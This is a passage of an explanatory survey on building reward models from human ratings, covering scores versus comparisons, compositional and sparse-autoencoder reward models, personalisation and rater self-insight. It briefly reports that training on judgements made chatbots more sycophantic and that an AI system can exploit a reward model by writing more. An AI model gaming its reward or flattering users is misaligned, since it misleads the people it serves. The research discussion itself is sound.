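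Her policy would be harder to estimate from her picks if she were more consistent. Suppose she always picks the response with the higher fitted score. Her weights of 10, 7.75 and −1.75 then predict her pick in all 28 pairs of the eight responses, but so do weights of 10, 2 and −1. Her picks would not show whether length matters to her three-quarters as much as accuracy or only a fifth as much. When a rater just says which response is better, we can estimate how strongly she prefers it only from how often her picks vary.

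Comparisons are also less informative when the rater's judgements are noisy. Suppose her noise is the same in both tasks, with the logistic scale of 10, and she judges pairs that differ only in length. Even a developer who already knew the scale would need her to compare about 210 pairs to estimate her weight on length as precisely as if she had scored both responses in 100 pairs. These counts ignore the time each judgement takes, and a rater may be quicker to choose between two responses than to score both.

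### Scores and comparisons from the same annotators

To test whether these differences matter in practice, developers need both scores and comparisons for the same responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both for Nvidia in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators saw a prompt with two responses and scored each on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then said which response was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie.

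Nvidia asked three to five annotators to judge each pair. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgements and removed pairs where those three still differed widely or averaged to no preference, which left 7,118 pairs. They trained several reward models from the same language model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should score the better of two responses higher.

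| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Squared error on helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on comparisons | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry loss weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Squared error on scores, then weighted Bradley-Terry on comparisons | 93.7 |
| Squared error on scores, then weighted Bradley-Terry on pairs derived from the same scores | 92.9 |

The ordinary loss treats "slightly better" and "much better" alike. The weighted version multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3 depending on how strongly annotators preferred one response, and with it comparisons work almost as well as scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels.

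Training on scores and then on comparisons gave the best result of the five. Converting the scores into pairs and training on them again did not help, which suggests that the real comparisons contained information that the scores lacked. The coarseness of the scoring scale could explain this. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5 per cent of cases.

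These gaps are small, and Wang and colleagues used RewardBench to choose which saved version of each model to report, so a difference of a few tenths of a point could be luck. RewardBench also does not test whether a reward model reproduces the annotators' cue weights. A model could learn to reward length too much and still score well if the better responses were easy to recognise for other reasons.

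### Changing the loss without changing the labels

When Wang and colleagues compared regression with Bradley-Terry, they changed both the labels and the loss. Sun and colleagues kept the comparison labels and changed only the loss. They argue that a reward model used to select the best response only needs to rank responses correctly. So they trained an ordinary classifier to predict, for each response separately, whether it had won its comparison, and used the classifier's output as the reward.

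Across more than 12,000 runs, the classifiers generally selected better responses than Bradley-Terry models. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10 per cent of labels were wrong. The labels again came from reward models, with artificial errors added, so the result may not hold for human mistakes that follow a pattern. The classifier also does not estimate a rater's policy in the usual sense, because a response's chance of winning depends on which other responses it was compared with.

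Newer papers treat the two objectives as closely related. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing squared error on scores also lowers an upper bound on how often a model orders pairs wrongly. A model can reverse two responses whose true scores differ by 10 points only if its errors on them add up to at least 10 points. But a model can order every pair correctly and still score every response 50 points too high. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula as a special case of a more general probabilistic reward model.

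A better loss does not show that the reward is right. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) treats two questions separately: what reward a model learns from a set of comparisons, and whether a high reward leads to good performance.

### When scores and comparisons disagree

In Wang and colleagues' study, annotators saw both responses before scoring either, and their scores agreed closely with their comparisons. After averaging across annotators, the difference in helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of preference.

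In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found much less agreement between scores and comparisons when different people did each. Thirteen crowd workers scored 1,000 responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Another thirteen compared the same responses in 500 pairs and could declare a tie. Bansal and colleagues combined the judgements of three workers per item and converted the scores into picks, so that a response with a 5 beat a response with a 4.

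The converted scores matched the comparisons on only 40.6 per cent of pairs. In another 45 per cent, one method gave a tie and the other gave a winner. In 14.2 per cent, the two methods picked opposite winners. The two responses' scores tended to be closer together in these pairs than in pairs where both methods picked the same winner.

But people also disagree when they do the same task. Bansal and colleagues found that one worker's comparisons agreed with the majority view of three others 62.7 per cent of the time, with half credit when only one of the two labels was a tie. By the same rule, scores and comparisons agree 40.6 + 45/2 = 63.1 per cent of the time. So most of the apparent conflict between the formats could be ordinary disagreement between people. The format may still have had some effect, because the scores and the comparisons each combined three workers' judgments, which should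 have removed some of the noise.

It is also unclear which cues the format affected. In their abstract, Bansal and colleagues report that raters scored dense responses higher but favoured accuracy when comparing. But in an example they discuss, the workers who compared responses preferred the dense one, while those who scored them marked it down. Length seemed to make little difference in either task, since preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words. However, they capped responses at 128 tokens (word fragments), so the workers never saw responses that differed by several hundred words, as a chatbot's can.

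The format also affected how well the resulting AI systems appeared to perform. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 responses from a small language model. When human judges compared the picked responses with those of an older OpenAI model, the responses picked by the reward model trained on comparisons won 45.1 per cent of the time, against 39.2 per cent for the one trained on scores and 33.9 per cent for random selection. When people scored the responses instead, the improvements over random selection were 4.3 percentage points for comparisons and 5 for scores. The advantage of training on comparisons had disappeared, though the difference between 4.3 and 5 points is too small to mean much in a test of 553 prompts.

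Wang and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. They fine-tuned a language model directly on either real comparisons or pairs derived from scores. The version trained on real comparisons scored higher on AlpacaEval (40.4 against 32.6), where an AI judge compares two answers. On MT Bench, where an AI judge scores each answer out of 10, the two were almost level, at 8.66 and 8.61.

### Why people may weigh cues differently

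Psychologists found such effects long before RLHF. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) described two road-safety programmes. One would reduce annual casualties to 500 for $55 million, and the other to 570 for $12 million. When participants had to choose, 67 per cent picked the programme with fewer casualties. Other participants saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the programme with fewer casualties.

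Tversky and his colleagues called this task matching. They argued that people give more weight to the most prominent attribute when they choose than when they match. People can choose an option because it saves more lives, but to match options they must decide how much money a given number of lives is worth. Scoring an AI response differs from matching, but it also requires a number. If the same effect applies, a rater who considers accuracy most important may give it more weight when she picks than when she scores. Her picks would then be closer to her stated priorities for a psychological reason unrelated to the loss function.

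Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries, shown separately or together. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered an average of $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. Seeing both dictionaries gave people a way to judge the number of entries.

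Many cues in AI responses are hard to judge from a single response. A rater may not notice that a recipe leaves out a step until she sees another that includes it. If two responses give different dates for the same event, she knows at least one is wrong. A rude tone, however, is usually obvious without a second response. Side-by-side judgements may therefore give more weight to omissions and errors than separate scores do.

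Bansal and colleagues also had raters score pairs of responses shown together. In 58 per cent of 500 pairs, these scores implied a different result from scores collected individually, even though both tasks used a scale from 1 to 7. This fits Hsee's explanation, but Bansal and colleagues did not report how often individual scores would change if raters scored the same responses again. A clean test would have the same raters score and compare responses, shown separately and side by side, and repeat some of the cases. It would also estimate cue weights for each task, which neither Bansal and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues did.

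### Choosing a format

Comparisons are a good choice when a system only has to select the best of several responses to the same prompt. They are also useful when many raters each judge a few items, because differences in the raters' generosity cancel out. Asking how much better the chosen response is takes little extra effort and recovers some of the information lost when raters only pick a winner. The pairwise objective itself probably adds little, since Chen and colleagues gained only a little from one in their reanalysis of PRISM.

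Scores are better when a developer needs a fixed standard, such as when removing every training example below a certain quality. Wang and colleagues' regression model gave helpfulness scores that were usually between 0 and 4, and each whole number had a defined meaning. The rewards from their best Bradley-Terry model ranged from −33.5 to about 2.7 on RewardBench, and a response with a reward of −15 was as likely to be the preferred one as the rejected one.

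Scores are also usually better for estimating one person's policy, because each judgement contains more information and a regression fitted to her scores alone accounts for her generosity in its constant. The cases should still resemble the situation the developer cares about. Someone using a chatbot normally reads one response, so scores collected one at a time better reflect her reaction to its tone or length. To find out how much a rater minds factual errors once she notices them, a developer should show her the responses side by side.

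## How is an estimated policy turned into a reward model?

A fitted policy is already a formula that turns the cues of a response into a number. To use it as a reward model, a developer has to apply it to responses that no rater has seen. Training an AI system can require rewards for millions of responses, which is too many for a researcher to code by hand, so a program must measure the cues.

### From judgements to a usable reward

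To build a reward model from the policy of the rater in the eight-case example, a developer first needs a way to code new responses as accurate or inaccurate, long or short, and hedged or unhedged. Counting words is easy. For the other two cues, the developer might ask a language model. The reward is then the weighted sum:

reward = 10A + 7.75L − 1.75H

The developer can drop the constant of 50 because it is the same for every response. Before relying on the reward, the developer should test it on held-out judgements, for example by counting how often the rater picked the response with the higher reward. This tests the measurement of the cues as well as the weights. If the language model mistakes a confident error for an accurate statement, the reward will be 20 points too high even if the estimated policy is right.

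The simplest way to use a reward is best-of-n sampling, in which the AI system writes several responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the system so that it tends to write such responses in the first place. Suppose the system offers three candidates:

| Candidate | Reward under her policy | Reward with the length weight set to 0 |
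|---|---|---|
| Accurate, short, unhedged | 4 | 11.75 |
| Accurate, long, hedged | 16 | 8.25 |
| Inaccurate, long, unhedged | −0.5 | −8.25 |

Her policy selects the long, hedged response. If the developer decides that length should not count, setting its weight to zero is enough to select the short one. The developer should do this after fitting the weights, not by leaving length out of the regression. If longer responses in the data tend to be more accurate, leaving length out would cause the weight on accuracy to include some of her preference for length.

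A standard neural reward model also ends in a weighted sum. In one built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the last layer multiplies 4,096 numbers that describe the response by 4,096 weights and adds up the results. But training adjusts the numbers and weights together, and none of the numbers is labeled with what it measures. A developer can test whether the model has picked up the rater's taste for length by lengthening some responses and seeing whether their rewards rise, but if it has, there is no single weight to change. The advantage is that the model can pick up cues nobody thought to list.

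### Asking a language model to measure named cues

In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) had a language model score every response on 13 features, such as factuality, readability and repetitiveness, and added length as a fourteenth. They then fitted a logistic regression that uses the differences between two responses' scores to predict which one was picked. This is policy capturing from picks, except that they pooled the labels from many raters.

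They tested the method on 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets. HH-RLHF contains comparisons that Anthropic collected from crowd workers, and Stanford Human Preferences contains pairs of online comments ranked by users' votes. As a baseline, they trained a standard reward model on the same data, starting from the same 3-billion-parameter language model that scored the features. A smaller model generated 16 responses to each prompt, and each reward model scored them. Claude 2 then judged the response each reward model scored highest against a random one from the same 16.

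On HH-RLHF, the compositional model's picks won 74.2 per cent of the time, compared with 58.8 per cent for the standard model's picks. On the other dataset, the figures were 58.0 and 56.4 per cent, a gap smaller than the standard errors. When GPT-3.5 scored the features instead, the win rates rose to 81.0 and 67.2 per cent.

The first result is large, but it is hard to say how much of it comes from the raters. "Helpfulness" is one of the 13 features, so its score partly reflects the judgment of the language model that assigns it, and Claude 2's judgments may agree with that score more than the raters' do. The raters' labels stayed the same when GPT-3.5 was used, so the improvement also shows how much depends on which model measures the cues.

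A model with 14 weights has little capacity to fit chance patterns in its training data. Go and colleagues trained two standard models on separate halves of the data, and did the same with two compositional models. They then used one model from each pair to choose from up to 256 candidates, and compared the scores that both models in the pair gave the chosen candidate. As the number of candidates grew, the standard models' scores moved further apart, while the compositional models' scores stayed much closer. A compositional model should therefore be harder for an AI system to exploit during training.

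The weights in a compositional model are the same for every prompt, although accuracy presumably matters more in medical advice than in a limerick. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, let the weights vary. Their model, ArmoRM, uses the frozen layers of an existing reward model and adds a linear regression that predicts ratings on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network, called a gate, reads only the prompt and returns 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1:

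reward = g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + g₁₉r₁₉

Each r is a predicted rating, and each g is the weight the gate gives it for this prompt. The regression learns from scores, and the gate then learns from pairwise comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss.

Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, and a gate without negative weights cannot cancel that. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the other ratings, choosing each multiple so that the adjusted rating was uncorrelated with verbosity in a reference dataset. This also removes any correlation that exists because longer answers contained more useful information.

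ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its frozen layers. But it was trained on eight further datasets of ratings and ten of comparisons, so the named objectives may not explain the higher score. Its policy is also harder to read than a list of 14 weights. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for inspecting reward models, warns that any single set of weights would misrepresent ArmoRM, because the gate changes them with the prompt.

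### Discovering cues in the data

Neither of these methods will measure a cue that nobody thinks to list. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, WIMHF, that finds cues without a list. It converts each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features while using only about four of them for any one pair. This restriction pushes each feature towards one recognisable difference, such as which response uses more emojis.

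The features start out as unnamed numbers. To describe a feature, Movva and colleagues ask GPT-5 what distinguishes the responses in five pairs where the feature is strong. A smaller language model then uses the description to label 300 other pairs, and they keep the feature only if these labels correlate with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features in a dataset pass.

The last step is a logistic regression on the raters' labels:

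P(A preferred) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the value of one feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and β measures how strongly the feature predicts the pick. The equation is fitted separately for each feature, so it controls for length but not for the other features. Two features that tend to occur together can therefore both get credit for the same picks.

The method separates what a dataset can show from what its raters favoured. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, the labels cannot show whether raters prefer formality. In PRISM, where 21 AI models wrote the responses, the features mostly concern style, tone and whether the model answered at all. In the Community Alignment dataset, where the responses came from one AI model prompted to express diverse values, they mostly concern content, such as optimism or social justice.

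Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems. The list below shows some of the features they found and the change in a response's chance of winning associated with each, with length held fixed.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
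| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

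Users of LMArena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, voted strongly against refusals. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs where this feature was strongest. Typically, one response refused a toxic request and the other complied, and users almost always chose the one that complied. Raters in HH-RLHF tended to favor refusals. A developer who mixes the two datasets, as is common, trains on labels that partly contradict each other.

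The sustainability result shows why a developer should read examples before trusting a weight. Three-quarters of the Community Alignment raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. In the examples, someone asks for help building a website or choosing an outfit for a formal event, and one response talks about renewable energy or thrift shops. The raters probably disliked the irrelevance. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability even when somebody asks about it.

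Movva and colleagues compared the features with a neural reward model trained on the same labels. They measured prediction by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Across five of the datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the neural model 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67 per cent of the neural model's improvement over guessing, but the share ranged from 93 per cent on LMArena to 30 per cent on HH-RLHF. A regression on all 1,536 numbers of the embedding achieved only 77 per cent, so most of the loss occurs before the embedding is reduced to 32 features. Embeddings probably contain little information about whether a statement is correct, which is also why the maths problems had to be excluded. The rater in the eight-case example cares most about accuracy, a cue this method might not find at all.

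The features resemble the reasons that raters give. Some Community Alignment raters explained their picks in writing, and in 60.4 per cent of 5,000 cases an AI judge matched the explanation to at least one of the four features most active in that pair, compared with 33.3 per cent for four random features. The judge ignored whether a feature raised or lowered a response's chance of winning, so an explanation that praised a list could match a feature that made lists less likely to win.

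WIMHF can also help a developer fix the training data for an ordinary reward model. Movva and colleagues took up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the preferred and rejected responses, and trained a neural reward model on the result. On RewardBench 2, accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, where guessing would score 25 per cent, and accuracy on the other questions did not change significantly. The "+37%" in their abstract is this difference in percentage points. They measured only how the reward model ranks responses and did not train an AI system with it. Swapping the responses is also only a correction if the original votes were mistakes, and the people who cast them might disagree that they were.

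Movva and colleagues made the same swap when they recalculated the ratings of 30 chatbots from the LMArena votes. Sixteen of the ratings changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Putting discovered cues inside a neural model

WIMHF analyses labels from outside the reward model, whereas *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces SARM, a reward model with a sparse autoencoder inside it. The researchers first train the autoencoder on the internal states of a Llama model as it reads general text. They then remove the second half of the Llama model and make the reward a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features, with weights learned from 80,000 comparisons. The largest version has about 65,000 features, of which fewer than 200 are active for any response.

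GPT-4o wrote descriptions of the features from passages that activate them. A feature it described as harmful actions and advice has a negative weight, and one about ethical considerations has a positive weight. The descriptions are loose. For example, the passages that activate a feature labelled "derogatory and offensive" include a bar joke and advice to live frugally under an alias.

Zhang and colleagues also edited the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe responses, multiplying it by a constant. Rewards for the preferred responses to safety questions rose, while other rewards barely changed. This shows that an edit can be selective, but they did not report whether it improved the ranking of responses or the output of an AI system.

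SARM was accurate even with readable features. Its largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, against 71.8 for a conventional reward model from the developers of SARM's training data and 66.5 for ArmoRM. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4, so the trained features improved accuracy. On the safety questions alone, SARM scored 91.3 and ArmoRM 82.2, both far above the 46.2 reached after the improvement on relabelled LMArena data.

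SARM probably does so well because it keeps more of what makes neural reward models accurate. The autoencoder stays fixed while the weights are learned, but training also changes the half of the Llama model that feeds it, so cue measurement and weighting still adapt to each other. However, SARM's 65,000 weights are harder to read than a set of 14.

### Correcting an AI judge

A developer may already have an AI judge that reads a response, writes a rationale and gives a score. Such scores often follow a different scale from people's, for instance because the judge is too lenient. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, leave the judge as it is and fit a regression on top:

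predicted human score = θ₁e₁ + θ₂e₂ + … + θ_d e_d + θ_b b + c

The e terms are the numbers in an embedding of the judge's rationale, b is the judge's own score, and c is a constant. If θ_b is 1 and c and every other θ are zero, the equation returns the judge's original score. Training on human scores can then improve on that starting point.

With 859 human ratings of text summaries, the regression cut the mean squared error of Prometheus, an AI model built for grading, from 6.35 to 2.63 on a seven-point scale. But the correlation with human scores rose only from 0.317 to 0.323, which means the predictions account for only about a tenth of the variation in those scores, and the rank correlation fell slightly. Giving every summary the average human score would have produced an error of at most about 2.9, so most of the improvement came from correcting Prometheus's scale.

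That correction does not help a developer who only needs to choose between two responses. The method did better on Nvidia's HelpSteer2 ratings, raising the correlation from 0.197 to 0.295. Sahoo and colleagues also built versions for pairwise comparisons, but they tested them on labels from synthetic data and GPT-4's rankings, so the results do not show how well the method predicts human choices. The method also does not produce a readable policy, because its weights apply to thousands of unnamed numbers that represent the judge's rationale.

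### Shared cues and personal weights

Most of these reward models describe an average rater. To represent individuals, a developer can measure the same cues for everyone and give each person her own weights:

reward for person i = wᵢ₁f₁ + wᵢ₂f₂ + … + wᵢₖfₖ

The f terms are features of the response that all raters share, and the w terms are person i's weights on those features. If a second rater agrees with the first about accuracy and hedging but has a weight of −5 on length, the reward model can use the same word counts and accuracy checks for both raters and change only the weight on length. Everyone's data help build the features, and each person's judgements have to determine only a few weights.

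Movva and colleagues tried this on Community Alignment, the only one of their datasets with enough judgements per person. They first used a random-slope model to estimate how much each feature's weight varied between raters. Raters disagreed most about whether a response should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. The average weight on paragraphs was −0.37, but its standard deviation across raters was 0.42, almost twice that of any other feature. They estimated that 18 per cent of raters preferred paragraphs.

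They then fitted an average policy to the less active raters. For each more active rater, they used up to 16 conversations to estimate a personal weight on this feature alone, pulled towards the average. This predicted the rater's other picks better, but AUC rose by at most 1.1 per cent. When there were few conversations to learn from, choosing those in which the feature was strongest gave larger gains. A small gain is unsurprising when only one weight changes, and the method lets a developer personalise formatting without changing the weights on political features. Estimating personal weights on many features would need more judgements than these raters supplied.

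Predicting which responses someone will pick is easier than producing responses she likes. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder task two years after the original PRISM study, when 530 of its 1,500 participants, from 52 countries, returned to talk to four versions of an AI system without knowing which was which. The first was the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B. The second was trained on the pooled judgements of all PRISM participants, and the third on the same judgements with personal weights. The fourth had a description of the participant in its prompt.

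To train the second and third versions, Kirk and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model itself and treats the change in a response's probability as its reward:

implicit reward = β log (probability after training / probability before training)

This quantity replaces r in the Bradley-Terry loss, and β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. In the personalised version, each participant has a set of weights on a shared bank of learned embeddings. The weighted sum becomes ten extra "tokens", strings of numbers that the system reads before the participant's prompt. This has the same structure as the equation for person i, but the features have no names, so one cannot tell from the weights whether someone likes long answers.

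Participants rated each conversation from 0 to 100. The personalised version scored 5.78 points above the unmodified one, and the pooled version 4.33 points above it. Personal weights therefore added about 1.46 points, a small but statistically significant difference. When participants ranked the four versions, the personalised version did not come first significantly more often than the pooled one. Compared with the unmodified version, they would have paid $0.43 more a week for the personalised version and $0.33 more for the pooled one.

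The version with a description in its prompt scored 3.61 points below the unmodified system. This comparison does not isolate the effect of using judgements rather than stated preferences, because some descriptions contained only demographic facts, and others summarised a participant's past judgements as well as her stated preferences. This version also came first significantly less often than the unmodified system, but it wrote the shortest responses, and the difference was no longer significant when Kirk and colleagues took length into account.

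Training on judgements made the system's responses longer and more sycophantic without anyone having to name either trait as a cue. The first replies of the two trained versions were on average 71 characters longer than those of the other two, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant picked a reply by 1.57. An AI grader also found the trained versions more specific, more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend, and participants were more likely to pick replies with each of these traits even after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. The personalised version kept a significant advantage over the unmodified system after that adjustment, so longer replies do not fully explain its advantage.

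### What a developer gains and loses

With named cues, a developer can notice such a weight before training an AI system with the reward model. If sycophancy has a large positive weight, the developer can reduce the weight or collect better data. But editing a cue's weight changes only the reward for what that cue measures. If the developer sets the weight on length to zero and keeps a positive weight on "enough detail", the AI system can still earn a higher reward by writing more. The developer has to look at the outputs to check for this, as with a neural reward model.

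Turning an estimated policy into a reward model usually loses some predictive accuracy, and how much depends on what the raters are judging. The features that WIMHF finds predict LMArena votes nearly as well as a neural model does, but they miss most of what a neural model can predict in HH-RLHF. SARM loses little or no accuracy, but its policy is too large to read in full. Training an AI system on the reward adds another risk, because the reward may leave out a cue that nobody measured. If it counts a response's accuracy, length and hedging but not its rudeness, the system isn't penalized for becoming rude. A neural model might have learned about rudeness from the labels, although it might also have learned something irrelevant.

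None of these studies trains one reward model on raters' fitted policies and another on the same raters' raw comparisons, then asks those raters to judge the resulting outputs. Go and colleagues came closest, since both of their reward models used the same data and underlying language model, but they pooled the raters and had an AI model judge the outputs. Kirk and colleagues brought the original raters back, but neither of their trained versions used named cues. A matched test would combine the two designs, and would also need the fitted policies and the neural model to have equally good measurements of the responses. Otherwise, an improvement from scoring cues with a better language model, such as GPT-3.5 in the compositional study, could be mistaken for an improvement from a better way of learning from raters.

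## Do people reward what they say they value?

If raters could describe their own policies accurately, developers could base the reward on their answers to a questionnaire instead of estimating the policies. Psychologists call the ability to describe one's own policy self-insight, and measure it by how closely the weights a person reports match the weights estimated from her judgements. They have disagreed for more than fifty years about how much self-insight people have.

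### Self-insight before chatbots

Early research suggested that people only partly know how they weigh cues when making judgements. *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971) reviewed research on judgement, including studies that compared the importance people said they gave each cue with the weights from a regression on their judgements, and found that the two only partly matched.

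In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the broader claim that people have little access to the causes of their own judgements. They studied explanations rather than numerical weights, and compared the causes people gave with influences that experimenters had arranged and with the guesses of outside observers. They argued that people explain a choice by drawing on a general theory of what ought to matter, so the explanation is right only when the theory is. A rater who says she picked a response because it was accurate may be repeating a common belief about good answers.

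Other researchers doubted the tests. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, found that people showed more insight when asked to recognise their policy than when asked to report it. In a recognition test, a judge sees several sets of weights, each estimated from a different person's judgements, and tries to pick out her own. Someone who can do this knows something about her policy, even if she is bad at reporting it by dividing 100 points among the cues.

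Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that every such test compares two reconstructions of a person's policy, one from their judgements and one from their description. An error in either reconstruction can look like poor insight. For example, a nurse who checks a patient's breathing first, and looks at the other signs only if the breathing is normal, cannot express that rule as a fixed set of weights. If the researcher asks for weights anyway, her answer will be wrong however well she understands her own rule.

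Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tried to remove this problem. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or two films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three common shortcuts. The researchers fitted several rules to each person's choices. A weighted sum, which earlier studies had assumed everybody used, fitted best for only 40 per cent of people.

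The reported and fitted weights correlated on average at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in the study of films. About half the participants in the studies of homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Other participants saw all of someone else's choices and earned money for describing that person's weights accurately. Their correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the people who made the choices knew something that was not obvious from the choices alone. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, whose predictions of the correlation averaged 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

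These results make it hard to argue that people generally don't know their own policies. But the task made those policies easier to report. The attributes were listed by name, participants knew from the start that they should notice how they chose, and they reported on choices they had just made. Someone comparing two chatbot answers gets no list of attributes and usually states her priorities before reading either one.

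### What PRISM participants rewarded

PRISM resembles that situation more closely. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) surveyed 1,500 people about their background and what they wanted from AI, and 1,396 of them went on to talk with AI models and rate the responses. Chen and colleagues analysed those 1,396 in a working paper of October 2026. Each participant had rated, from 0 to 100, how important it was that an AI model be factual, safe, creative and so on. The analysis uses the seven priorities that also appeared in the questions participants answered after each conversation.

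At the start of a conversation, up to four AI models answered the same prompt, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues fitted a regression to 29,347 of these scores, with a separate constant for each conversation, so its weights come only from differences between answers to the same prompt. Other constants account for which AI model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen.

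The table gives the weight on each of Chen and colleagues' 12 text features, in points per standard deviation of the feature within a conversation. They call the seven features that match surveyed attributes "text proxies".

| Feature of the response | Attribute in the survey | Average stated importance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | None | – | 5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | 3.69 |
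| Refusals and AI disclaimers | None | – | −2.14 |
| Lists, headings and bold lines | None | – | 1.93 |
| Coherence (not cut off or repetitive) | Well-written and coherent | 86.8 | 1.58 |
| Similarity to the participant's description of herself | Reflects my values or culture | 54.2 | 0.83 |
| Phrases that introduce other viewpoints | Summarises multiple viewpoints | 76.0 | 0.65 |
| Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | Factual and informative | 88.7 | −0.51 |
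| Positive sentiment | None | – | 0.19 |
| Praise for the user | None | – | 0.09 |
| Variety of vocabulary | Creative and inspiring | 69.8 | −0.07 |
| Warnings and caveats | Safe | 80.5 | 0.05 |

Length has the largest weight. The identity of the AI model and the screen position account for 19.5 per cent of the variation in scores within conversations. Adding the seven proxies raises this to 22.6 per cent, while adding the five features missing from the survey instead raises it slightly more, to 23.1 per cent. Adding all 12 raises it to 25.6 per cent, which leaves most of what made participants score one answer above another unexplained.

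Later in each conversation, participants compared two answers from the same AI model. This rules out the possibility that they favoured longer answers because they liked the models that wrote them, for reasons the constants don't capture. Longer answers still scored higher, but the weight on length was only 1.84. The weights from the opening answers predicted the preferred answer in 54.8 per cent of these 17,908 pairs, not much better than chance.

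The AI models date from late 2023, and their answers were short, with a median of 57 words. A length limit cut off 12.9 per cent of answers mid-sentence. People who prefer 80 words to 40 may not prefer 800 to 400. The weight on length is also not evidence that participants were wrong to reward it, since a longer answer can contain more useful information.

### The answer depends on the measure

It is tempting to conclude from the table that participants say they want facts and then ignore them. But averages cannot show whether the people who care most about an attribute reward it most. Chen and colleagues tested this by letting each weight depend on the participant's own priorities:

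weight of participant i on feature k = βₖ + γₖSᵢₖ

Here βₖ is the weight on attribute k for a participant who gives it average priority. Sᵢₖ is participant i's relative priority for attribute k, which is how many standard deviations her rating of it is above her average rating across the seven attributes. If her ratings average 80 with a standard deviation of 10, and she gives factuality 90, her relative priority for factuality is +1. The 33 participants who gave all seven attributes the same rating have no relative priorities and are excluded. The coefficient γₖ is positive if people who give attribute k a higher relative priority also reward it more.

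Helpfulness gave the clearest signal, with a γ of 0.69. A participant with a relative priority of +1 for helpfulness would give similarity to the prompt a weight of about 4.4, and one with −1 would give it about 3.0. Even this result was no longer statistically significant once Chen and colleagues corrected for testing seven attributes, though it was when they used the raw importance ratings. The average γ over all seven was 0.09, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.08 to 0.25, so on this measure stated priorities barely predict what people reward.

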